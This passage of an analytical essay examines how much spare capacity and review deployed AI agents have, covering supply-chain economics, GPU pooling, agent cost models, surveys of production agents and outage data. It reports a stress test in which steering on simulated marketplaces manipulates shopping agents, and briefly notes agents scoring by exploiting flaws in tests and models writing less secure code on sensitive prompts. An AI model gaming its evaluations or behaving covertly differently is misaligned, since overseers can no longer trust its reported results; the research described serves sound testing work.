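Warning the firms that a shock is possible may not help. They can remain at the threshold even then, because each would rather let the others pay. A small subsidy for better links makes the network more productive in normal times but leaves it fragile, because firms cut their own spending by about the same amount. Governments would need to provide a large and permanent subsidy or act quickly after a shock, for example by sending soldiers to fill in for missing transport workers.

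### Other sources of the gap

Several other models also predict too little reserve. In *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024), a few suppliers must install capacity before they know how much customers will want. A shortage lets them raise their prices, so they have less reason to avoid one. Part of the savings from spare capacity goes to their customers through lower prices. Capponi and colleagues stress that too much capacity can be as wasteful as too little, but suppliers in their model always lean towards too little.

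*Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2025) argues that suppliers specialise too much. A battery that closely suits one type of electric car is worth more to the carmaker, but if the carmaker loses its supplier, it will take longer to find a compatible replacement. Meanwhile, the makers of the car's tyres and cameras also lose sales, and the battery maker has no reason to take their losses into account. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) finds that firms choosing suppliers similarly ignore the protection a second supplier would give the firms they sell to. Each added supplier also brings a smaller gain, because it is increasingly likely to fail at the same time as the existing ones.

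Firms can also hold too much reserve. In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) studied firms that need one critical input and can pay for a backup supplier. When a disruption closes its rivals, a firm with a backup wins their customers. Society gains less from this than the firm does, so firms may pay for more backup than is worthwhile for society. But consumers also gain from having the product available, and the firm can't capture all of that gain, which pushes it toward too little backup.

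How buyers respond to prices determines which effect is larger. Under a standard assumption about demand, the two cancel out, and a subsidy for backup suppliers is useful only to offset the harm from high mark-ups. If buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which Grossman and colleagues consider typical of many consumer goods, firms can hold too much reserve. Even where individual firms hold too little, the loss to the economy may be limited. Calvó López and Golub point out in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that an economy has more ways to find substitutes than a single company.

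Much of the disagreement comes from how many tailored inputs each paper assumes. Grossman and colleagues assume a single input, so a stoppage at one supplier doesn't idle the makers of other parts. Ferrari and Pesaresi find that the distortion in their model disappears if the product needs only one input. For AI agents, it therefore matters how many hard-to-replace inputs an agent needs, how quickly a deployer can replace them, and who bears the loss when computing capacity runs short.

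### Idle machines instead of full warehouses

Computing capacity can't be stored the way a factory stores brackets for use during a stoppage, because machine time that goes unused is lost. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. A reserve therefore has to consist of machines that are idle or doing work that can wait. *Valve* (2026) reports that operators who promise fast answers usually keep enough GPUs for peak demand, which leaves many of them underused on average.

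In this respect the pressure to be lean is stronger than in manufacturing, because a factory can build up stock in a quiet month and use it in a busy one, while an AI provider must have enough machines for its busiest hour all year. Ortiz's estimates of the extra losses lean firms suffer also concern stocks of materials, so they don't show how large those losses would be in computing.

But idle machines, unlike spare brackets on a shelf, can earn money. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, describe a system that keeps an unused model in the server's ordinary memory and lends its GPUs to lower-priority work. A large model can return from that memory in about four seconds, while starting it from scratch takes more than four minutes. Using a week of records from 1,100 GPUs, they calculate that up to 38% of GPU time could be lent. If every return took four minutes, the share would be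 below 8%, because most services would respond more slowly than promised. These GPUs served rarely used models, so busier services would have less GPU time to lend.

Lending of this kind makes a larger reserve affordable. If the company in the newsvendor example earned 60 cents from each idle unit, that unit would cost it 40 cents instead of $1, and the company would hold 34 spare units instead of 26. The lent capacity counts as reserve only if the borrowers' work can stop at short notice. Research jobs and overnight reports usually can, but a second company's customer service can't, so capacity that a provider lent for customer service would no longer be part of its reserve.

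### What pooling saves and what it risks

Computing capacity is also easy to share. Suppose 100 companies each have the demand described above, and their busy days are independent of each other. If each holds its own reserve, they need about 2,560 spare units in total to cover 90% of days. If they share a single provider, many of the highs and lows in demand cancel out. The standard deviation of their combined demand is only ten times that of one company, so about 256 spare units are enough.

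A surge that hits everybody reverses the advantage:

| | 100 separate reserves | One shared reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Spare units | 2,560 | 256 |
| Average shortage on an ordinary day | 95 | 9 |
| Average shortage if everyone's demand rises by 10% | 248 | 744 |

The shared reserve does better on ordinary days but worse in the surge, much like the lean manufacturers that were steadier in most years and more exposed in bad ones. Sharing itself does no harm, since a provider that pooled all 2,560 spare units would get through the surge easily. But under the newsvendor rule, it has no reason to keep more than 256.

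Even a weak tendency for companies' demands to move together greatly increases the reserve they need. If the correlation between any two companies' demand is 0.1, the pool needs about 850 spare units to cover 90% of days. Real users do keep similar hours. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* that requests to an agent platform with over 10,000 GPUs fell on weekday nights to 17.6% of their daytime level. Tasks started automatically by software made up 36% of the total and were spread more evenly over the day. As more work starts that way, ordinary peaks may flatten.

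Providers can also pool capacity across time zones. *SkyWalker* (2025) calculates from records of chatbot requests in five regions that buying capacity for the combined peak costs 40.5% less than buying enough for each region's own peak. Pooling across models can save even more. Alibaba Cloud cut the number of GPUs it needed to serve a group of models from 1,192 to 213, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Its system, described in *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets one GPU serve several models by switching between them while they generate text. Such savings add to the reserve only if the operator keeps the freed machines available, which it has little reason to do once it no longer needs them.

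Better forecasts have a similar effect. *WarmServe* (2025) predicts each model's peak load from recent hours and previous days, with an average accuracy of 92.7%. Under the newsvendor rule, spare capacity is proportional to the uncertainty in demand. If forecasts halved that uncertainty, the company in the example would hold 13 spare units instead of 26 and still cover 90% of days. It would be no worse off in normal times, but it would have only half the reserve for a surge unlike anything in the past data.

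All these methods let AI providers meet ordinary variation in demand with far less idle equipment, which weakens the comparison with manufacturing for that kind of variation. But the remaining reserve is sized for demand that varies independently across users, so the comparison becomes stronger for shocks that hit many users at once.

### Extra checking on demand

A deployer can add extra checking when it is needed instead of keeping it in reserve. If forged receipts suddenly multiply, the retailer can have a second model examining every refund within seconds, and stop paying for it when the forgeries subside. A factory could not double its inspectors that fast. Keeping little of this kind of reserve on an ordinary day therefore does little harm, provided that somebody notices the trouble and computing capacity is available to buy.

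Extra computing capacity may not be available when a firm needs it. *WANSpec* (2026) points out that the newest GPUs are usually available in only a few cloud regions, and that Amazon's documentation warns that the company may restrict requests at peak times. Many firms are also likely to want extra checking at the same time. In the pooling example, just one company in ten doubling its use of the model to check everything could cause a 10% surge. Many more than one in ten might want to do this after news of a weakness in a widely used model.

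A deployer that plans to buy checks when it needs them is therefore relying on its provider's reserve, which the provider has its own reasons to keep small. When the provider turns away a request, it loses its profit on that request, while the deployer loses the value of the work. If the profit is $3 and the work is worth $9, the provider is in the same position as the company whose customers bore two thirds of the loss. Providers that can raise prices in a shortage also have the incentive that Capponi and colleagues describe.

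Capponi and colleagues also find that heavy reliance on last-minute purchases worsens the underinvestment, because suppliers can't count on recovering the cost of capacity they install. They favour advance orders, which guarantee the supplier some income. Long-term commitments are the equivalent in computing. According to *SkyWalker*, companies that serve models in several regions typically make them, partly to avoid shortages when demand jumps. A small deployer that pays by the token usually has no capacity reserved. If governments subsidised reserves, they might do best to start with the suppliers. Grossman, Helpman and Sabal find in *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* that when governments can't subsidise the transactions themselves, the best subsidies for resilience are often larger near the start of a chain than near its end.

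### How replaceable are an agent's suppliers?

Manufacturers need about three months to search for a single new supplier, according to a McKinsey report that Ferrari and Pesaresi cite. A deployer can redirect its requests to another model provider much faster if its software allows it. In that respect, an agent could be far more resilient than a car factory.

A deployer can reduce this advantage by writing instructions and tests around one model. Like the specialised battery, these improve results on ordinary days but make switching slower. Ferrari and Pesaresi propose a compatibility standard as a remedy, such as the European rule on phone chargers. A common request format would let a retailer's software reach a second model, but it couldn't guarantee that the second model would apply the refund policy in the same way.

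The refund agent's weakest link may be the order database rather than the model. Ferrari and Pesaresi argue that the weakest link in a chain is the input most likely to fail and then go unreplaced, which need not be the one that fails most often. The agent can't work without a model, the order database and the payment system, so spare model capacity doesn't help when the database is down. The model provider might have more outages than the database, but the retailer can find another provider, whereas it can't find another copy of its order records at short notice.

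Such an agent fits the model of Elliott and colleagues in one respect, since it requires several inputs at once, often with only one source for each. But the sudden collapse in that model also requires a long chain, which most agents don't have. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, most workflows were small, and half of all tasks used at most two model calls. In the earlier table, lowering link reliability from 85% to 80% reduces output after three stages by nine percentage points, which is serious but not a collapse. The GPU supply chain is long, but a break in it would mainly delay new machines, while existing ones would keep running. The danger would grow if companies built agents on other companies' agents, several layers deep, with thin profits at every layer.

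Human review is the reserve that most resembles a manufacturer's. In the terms used by Capponi and colleagues, trained reviewers are capacity that a firm must install before it knows what demand will be. A retailer that needs more reviewers within an hour can't hire people who already know its refund policy. Reviewers who know another company's policy are of limited use, so pooling reviewers across companies saves little. A retailer's reviewers can do other work on quiet days, as an idle GPU can, but the retailer pays their wages all year.

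## What does robustness cost in a deployed AI agent?

A retailer can buy or cut several safeguards for its AI agent: a larger model, more reasoning effort, retries, automatic checks, a fallback provider and human reviewers, whom it pays all year. These protect against different failures. Some cost almost nothing, while human review can cost more than all the computing the agent uses.

### A larger model and more reasoning

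A larger model and higher reasoning effort both protect an agent against misjudgments, such as accepting a forged receipt or believing a misleading web page. The choice of model can change the cost many times over. Stakenborg estimates that one agent step costs about 2 cents with a cheap model and a short history, and about 55 cents with a leading model and a long history.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested what the extra money buys by building nine simulated online marketplaces and sending agents to shop in them. For each request, exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every preference the user had stated. The agents shopped on a neutral version of each site and on a version that steered them towards other products. The steering used eight common commercial practices, such as sponsored listings, rankings that favour the platform's choice, and prices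 that leave out necessary extras until late in the purchase. The products and final prices were the same in both versions, and none of the information was false.

Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the steering sites. Larger models did better only in the newer generation. On 20 general retail tasks with steering, at low reasoning effort, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) chose the best product 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored 0%, so a deployer would have gained nothing on these tasks by paying for the largest.

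More reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 51.7% at low effort to 90.0% at high. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3% at high. Each setting had 60 attempts, so GPT-5.5's medium and high scores differ by a single purchase.

On the neutral version of the same tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase in all 60 attempts at low effort. A deployer that tested its agent only on neutral sites would conclude that high effort was a waste of money. Suppose high effort adds 20 cents to the cost of a purchase, and the best product is worth $10 more to the user than the one the agent would otherwise buy. At the measured rates, high effort pays for itself if more than about 5% of purchases happen on sites that steer the agent. Real platforms use these practices every day, so this kind of robustness is useful in routine operation as well as in rare shocks.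 However, the deployer may be paying the extra 20 cents for a benefit that goes to the user.

High effort failed completely on a harder set of tasks, with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product 90.0% of the time without steering, but in none of 50 attempts with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable, so extra reasoning about the products on that page could not reveal a better one further back. Li and colleagues also swapped the order of two equally important preferences and found that, of the products it had seen, the agent usually bought the one that was best on the preference named first. Bai and colleagues saw a similar limit in coding, where accuracy levelled off as runs became more expensive.

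The experiment stress-tests shopping agents and does not estimate how often they fail in practice. Most comparisons switched on all eight practices at once, and the favoured products never included the best one. But sponsored listings alone cut GPT-5.6-Sol's score at low effort from 100% to 63.3%, and real sites sometimes also make false claims, which the experiment left out.

### Automatic checks and retries

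Automatic checks protect against errors that the agent could find if prompted to look. Li and colleagues wrote software that makes the agent record the user's requirements before browsing. It also gives the agent a tool to check, before paying, whether it has searched widely enough and knows the full price. With this software, GPT-5.6-Terra's score on the retail tasks rose from 11.7% to 66.7%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the harder tasks rose from zero to 80.0%.

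The agents took 2.6 times as long and 2.3 times as many steps. The extra time alone does not explain the gain, because agents given written instructions to behave the same way took 2.2 times as long but reached only 30.0% on the retail tasks and 13.3% on the harder ones. Most of the benefit on the harder tasks came from the checking tool; agents with only that tool reached 66.7%. Each of these results comes from only 15 attempts.

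If cost is proportional to running time, the checks more than halve the cost of each best purchase on a site that steers the agent. Without them, GPT-5.6-Terra needs about 8.5 attempts to make one best purchase. With them, it needs 1.5 attempts, each 2.6 times as expensive, for a total of 3.9 times the cost of one unchecked attempt. On a site where the agent would have chosen well anyway, most of the extra spending is wasted.

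A deployer can also have a second model check the first. In Stakenborg's example, the checker would catch 90% of errors if its mistakes were independent of the agent's, but shared blind spots cut that to 45%. If the agent is right half the time, 64% of the work that passes is then correct. Stakenborg assumes the amount of overlap, which nobody has measured. Software tests and other mechanical checks avoid this problem if someone other than the agent wrote them, and they cost little to run. Stakenborg suggests this helps explain why coding agents succeeded commercially before others.

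Retries protect against bad luck, such as a database lookup that times out or an early wrong turn. An agent that succeeds with probability *P* on each attempt would need 1/*P* attempts on average if attempts were independent, but attempts at the same task are not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit METR, reports that on tasks of a length at which GPT-5 succeeds about half the time, it always completed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

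If the agent succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group, five attempts at every task would complete about 66% of all tasks, compared with 97% if it had an even chance on every task. Retries also require some kind of check, because the deployer has to know which attempt worked.

### A fallback provider and human review

A fallback provider protects against an outage, a price rise or the withdrawal of a model. Most of its cost is the work of preparing and testing the second model. METR's staff do similar work for each new model they evaluate. Before the full test begins, they arrange access, try the model on a small set of tasks, choose the software that will run it and fix spurious failures.

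Keeping a fallback in working order can be cheap. If the retailer sends 1% of its refund requests to the second provider, and that provider charges twice as much, the retailer's bill for model calls rises by 1%. Someone also has to compare the results. Skipping that work is risky because models differ greatly in how well they resist pressure, even when the same software runs them. A shopping service that fell back from GPT-5.6-Sol to GPT-5.6-Terra would stay online, but its score at low effort on the retail tasks with steering would drop from 51.7% to 11.7%. The checking software wouldn't necessarily recover the lost points. It raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, only from zero to 4.2% until Li and colleagues gave the model extra training.

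Human review protects against errors that no automatic check recognises, including the silent degradation that Shelby describes. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes reviewing each refund, review costs $1 per refund, which may be more than all the computing for that refund.

For work that depends on judgment, models still need that review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

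Review also takes time. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Equipment failures cause part of the delay, and several people check any run in which the agent may have scored by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

### The cost of a week's work

Stakenborg's cost model (2026) combines the costs of retries, computing and human review. It relies on the time horizon, or T50, the task length at which an agent succeeds in half its attempts. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, so a 40-hour task is a week's work for a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster.

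The model needs a rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that a declining failure rate fits about equally well. On that view, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

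exp(−ln 2 × (*t*/T50)^κ).

The exponent κ (kappa) sets how quickly the failure rate declines. At κ = 1 the rate is constant and the formula gives Ord's rule. Hamilton estimates κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. With κ = 0.7, the agent in Ord's example would complete 32% of two-hour tasks and 16% of four-hour tasks. For a given horizon, an agent with a declining failure rate completes more long tasks but slightly fewer short ones. An agent with a five-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks at κ = 0.7, compared with 87% at a constant rate.

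Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. The two rules differ most for very long tasks, but few measurements exist there, so there is little evidence about which rule holds. Hamilton found no sign that larger models have a lower κ. Stakenborg infers that the limit comes from how current models are built, because they don't learn from a task as they work on it. The estimates for individual models are too uncertain to settle the matter.

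Stakenborg assumes that for each hour of human work, an agent takes 80 steps at 22 cents each, or $17.60 in computing. After every attempt, a person paid $150 an hour reviews the result for 20% of the task's length. For a 40-hour task, one attempt therefore costs $704 in computing and $1,200 for eight hours of review. Paying a person to do the whole task would cost $6,000.

With κ = 0.7, the average cost of a successful result depends on the time horizon as follows. The last column shows the total if the failure rate were constant.

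| Time horizon | Success per attempt | Attempts needed | Computing | Review | Total | Total at constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5% | 19.5 | $13,700 | $23,400 | $37,200 | $487,000 |
| 12 hours | 20% | 5.0 | $3,500 | $6,000 | $9,500 | $19,200 |
| 20 hours | 32% | 3.1 | $2,200 | $3,700 | $5,900 | $7,600 |
| 27 hours | 40% | 2.5 | $1,800 | $3,000 | $4,700 | $5,300 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 2.0 | $1,400 | $2,400 | $3,800 | $3,800 |

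At five hours the agent costs about six times as much as a person, and at 27 hours it costs about a fifth less than a person. The choice between Ord's rule and Hamilton's matters a great deal for tasks far beyond the horizon but very little for tasks near it.

No sensible firm would pay for 19.5 attempts. A firm could instead let the agent try once and, if it fails, give the job to a person. That would cost about $7,600 on average with a five-hour horizon and $5,500 with a 27-hour one. The $37,200 is better read as a sign that a firm shouldn't use the agent for that task.

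Review makes up 63% of the cost in every row, so cheaper computing can cut the total by at most 37%. Even if computing were free, the agent would need a horizon of at least 12 hours to cost less than a person on this task. More careful review can also eliminate the saving. At a 27-hour horizon, raising review from 20% to 30% of the task's length brings the total to about $6,200, slightly more than the person costs.

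The assumption of a fixed price per step is also doubtful. More capable models often use more computing per step. In some other calculations, Stakenborg raises the price to 50 cents by the time the horizon reaches 40 hours. At 27 hours, the agent becomes more expensive than the person once a step costs more than about 38 cents. Long tasks may also raise the price, because the agent re-reads its growing history at each step.

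The model also assumes that attempts are independent, that reviewers catch every failure and that a failed attempt is worth nothing. METR's results for GPT-5 contradict the assumption of independence, so some tasks would cost more than the table shows, and others would not succeed at any price. Treating failed attempts as worthless tends to overstate the cost, because a person can often finish a job that the agent has partly done.

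Some checks reduce the total cost. Suppose the firm can split the 40-hour task into four ten-hour parts and have a person review each part before the next starts. A failed attempt then wastes ten hours instead of 40. At a 27-hour horizon the total falls from about $4,700 to $2,700, and no more than ten hours of work goes unreviewed at a time. This works only if the task divides cleanly and a reviewer can judge each part separately. METR chooses tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces, so the saving may be smaller for tasks like those.

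### Which time horizon applies?

Stakenborg's forecasts start from a horizon of five hours in February 2026 and assume that it doubles every seven months, reaching about 12 hours in November 2026 and 40 hours in November 2027. Measured horizons have grown faster. The latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, though most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In the table, the agent becomes cheaper than a person at a horizon of about 19.5 hours. Stakenborg expected that point in April 2027, but on METR's figures the best models have already passed it.

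If a working week means a 40-hour horizon, the best models reached it a year earlier than Stakenborg projected. At that horizon, an agent would cost about as much as a person for two weeks of work, assuming the same prices and amount of review.

Part of the difference comes from the starting point. The five-hour estimate was for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had estimated about 12 hours for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, by early March 2026. Starting from 12 hours in February, even doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to about 29 hours by November. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which in Stakenborg's model corresponds to a cost of $33,000 down to $3,100 for the week's work. METR has also added harder tasks since then, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable.

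The time horizon's growth rate is more certain than its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. For an agent with a measured horizon of 27 hours, an error that large would put the cost of the week's work anywhere between $3,200 and $9,800.

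Agents may have a much shorter time horizon on actual work than on METR's tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and METR's researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

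A success rate of 46% on such tasks suggests a horizon of about three hours. Under Stakenborg's model, a week's work would then require about 70 attempts and $133,000. An agent with that horizon is still useful for short jobs, but not for a week of unsupervised research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compares these estimates mainly with extrapolations from METR's chart, not with METR's own measurements, and an 80% horizon is by definition shorter than a 50% horizon. Even so, a deployer that estimated its agents' horizon from a benchmark of tidy tasks could badly underestimate how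 many failures its reviewers would have to catch.

### What happens to a firm that drops review

In the 27-hour example, review accounts for $3,000 of the $4,700. A firm that dropped it would no longer know which attempts had succeeded, so it couldn't retry only the failures. If it delivered the first result each time, it would pay $704 per job, but 60% of the jobs would be wrong.

Stakenborg examines a firm that sells two-week tasks and uses an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The firm makes $3,259 on each job if people review the work, and $8,492 if nobody does. These figures imply that a job sells for about $15,000 and that clients reject about a third of the unreviewed work. Since the agent succeeds 32% of the time, they also imply that clients accept roughly another third of the jobs without noticing that the work is wrong.

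Agents' speed hurts this firm, which has no human review. An agent can finish two weeks of human work in a few days, so each client might receive ten jobs a month. At that rate, 98% of clients find at least one bad job every month. Stakenborg simulated the result with 100 starting clients, and the firm's reputation affected how many new ones it won. When only 10% of the clients who had found a bad job left each month, a competitor that kept human review earned more per month after about seven months and more in total after about 15. In that case, the firm without review had seven clients left after two years. When half of the clients who had found a bad job left each month, the competitor was ahead in total after about five months.

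Stakenborg calls these timings illustrative because the model is simple and its parameters don't come from data on real clients. The model also gives the careless firm a very unreliable agent. If the agent were right 95% of the time and clients still noticed half of the bad jobs, fewer clients would leave. But the careless firm would also save less by dropping review, because its competitor, which keeps review, would pay for fewer repeat attempts. A rough calculation, which ignores new clients and assumes that 10% of disappointed clients leave each month, shows the competitor still earning more per month after about eight months, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on an agent that usually fails.

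It depends much more on how often clients buy. Suppose each client orders one job a year, such as an audit, and 30% leave after a bad one. With Stakenborg's original margins and rejection rate, the firm without review would make a higher yearly profit than the firm with review for about nine years. Stakenborg names such occasional work as a weak point, along with work a company does for itself, where no client leaves when the result is bad.

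Cheaper computing may also weaken the case for review. At 5 cents a step, review would account for 88% of the cost of each attempt, and a manager could save far more by cutting it than by choosing a cheaper model. The firm might replace its human reviewers with a second model. Stakenborg warns that such a check could be good enough to keep clients but too weak to catch subtle errors. Clients leave only over mistakes they notice, so the firm could keep delivering work with unnoticed mistakes without losing business.

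## How much reserve do deployed agents have today?

Stakenborg's model explains how a firm could profit from dropping human review, but not how many firms do so. In 2025, most of the firms that let researchers look still had people close to the work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November of that year. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Their answers on the points that matter here were:

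| Question | Answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person steps in? | At most 10 in 68% of systems, fewer than 5 in 47% | 60 |
| Who or what checks that the output is correct? | A person in 74%, a second model in 52%, fixed rules in 42% | 31 |
| How many models does the system use? | One in 41%, several in 59% | 22 |
| How long may a response take? | Minutes or longer in 66% | 53 |

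Every question was optional, so the samples are small. The 74% is based on 31 answers, and chance alone could move it by about 15 points in either direction. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the figures as estimates for all agents. Firms that run agents without checks are probably less willing to talk about them, so human review may be rarer than the table shows.

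### Steps, checks and people

The interviewed teams limited their agents' steps, partly because the agents' plans were unpredictable. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. Another can read a company's live systems and write bug reports, but can't change the systems. These limits reduce the damage from each failure, so the agents need less reserve capacity, though the limits aren't reserve capacity themselves.

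The 74% is the share of systems in which a person helps check correctness, during development or in use, not the share of outputs that a person reads. Two of the teams had a second model score each response, sent the doubtful ones to an expert and sampled some of the rest at random. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and live comparisons instead. Many tasks had no quick automatic check. An AI insurance agent's mistakes, for example, may be noticed only when an approval is late or the insurer loses money.

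The reasons firms gave for building agents suggest that this review is under pressure. Practitioners cited higher productivity for 80% of deployed systems and fewer hours of human work for 72%, but lower risk for only 12%. A firm that bought an agent to save staff time will scrutinize the hours its staff spend checking the agent's work. Some firms may also have dropped limits that made sense in 2025, because agents have improved since the survey. At the pace METR reports, the best models' time horizon has grown about tenfold in a year.

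Many of these agents have spare time, a reserve that costs almost nothing. Fifteen of the 20 teams ran agents that can work in the background, and some process their requests in hourly or overnight batches. Unlike an agent that answers the telephone, one that prepares paperwork overnight can wait out a three-hour outage.

### Which models firms pay for

Effort within a task is harder to observe than review. The choice of model is only an indirect sign of it, since a firm can buy the best model and run it at its lowest setting. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Teams tried the strongest models they could get, and said running costs were negligible compared with the wages of the doctors and senior engineers whose time the agents saved. The other three used open models they could run themselves, for reasons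 such as the cost of high volumes or rules against sharing data.

A year later cost seems to matter more, though the evidence is patchier. Kerravala (2026), in *Agents are breaking AI economics*, quotes Tim Finley, an executive at the database company Couchbase, who says customers switch to weaker models once they see the bill for full-scale use. Couchbase sells software that reduces such bills, so Finley has an interest in the claim, but Kerravala hears the same from IT managers.

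A congressional investigation provides better documented cases. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attribute this use to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. One measure in the report, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a download for a student's experiment counts as much as one for a company's product.

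Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each day they power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and they summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. At that volume, cutting one cent from each exchange or summary would save about $1.2 million a year. The two sets of evidence are consistent if firms economise on models mainly where they have many runs and each run replaces cheap work. A hospital whose agent saves an hour of a doctor's time gains little from a cheaper model.

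A cheaper model isn't always less robust, and it may be good enough for summarising a phone call. But the chairs warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They cite research finding that some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The chairs were arguing for restrictions on the models, and they chose the three companies as illustrations.

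### How easily could deployers switch?

More than half of the systems in the survey used several models, but the extra models weren't necessarily spares. The interviewed teams often gave each model a different job, such as a small one for simple steps and a large one for hard ones, or a speech model alongside a language model. An agent that needs both models is more exposed to outages than an agent that needs only one. If each model is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are available only 99.0% of the time. Some teams did keep an old model that could serve as a fallback, but they kept it running beside its successor because the new model broke the instructions and tests they had fitted to the old one.

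DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated for the committees that it could switch away from most of its uses almost immediately, but that one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months to replace, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Manufacturers need about half that time to search for a new supplier. So a company can have ample redundancy in one product and almost none in another, and you couldn't tell which by counting its models. Because this is one firm's account of itself, it doesn't establish how many deployers could do the same.

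In one respect, the move to cheap open-weight models has added reserve. A developer can't withdraw a model that a company has downloaded, and the company can move it to other machines if its usual host fails. Access to new versions is less certain. The committees say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm that chose a model for its price could therefore keep its current copy but pay more for the next version.

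Some redundancy may also be illusory. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, a customer that used Composer 2 with a Moonshot model as its fallback would have believed the two were unrelated.

### What Ookla counted

Providers rarely publish how many machines stand idle, so the public evidence on computing capacity is plentiful but indirect. Much of it consists of complaints, such as those people submit to Ookla's website Downdetector when a service isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, covering four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and the cloud platforms of Amazon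 and Microsoft.

Ookla counts a day of heavy disruption when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. If two services have a heavy day on the same date, Ookla counts two. The four AI services had six heavy days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of those 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

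The definition exaggerates trouble at a fast-growing service. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so nearly 200 of the 471 days used to calculate its median had close to zero. That median is near the 15th percentile of Claude's daily reports after mid-July, so a day counts as heavy if it has ten times the reports of a quiet day in that later period, rather than ten times those of a typical one. Growth also brings any service closer to the threshold. If its number of users grows fivefold, reports rise tenfold when the share of users who complain doubles.

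The other three services together had 12 heavy days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier. That increase is far smaller than the one from six to 51, and even it may partly reflect growth in users. Gemini's heavy days coincided with a rise from 750 million users in late 2025 to 900 million by May 2026, according to nocode.tech, a website for people who build software without writing code.

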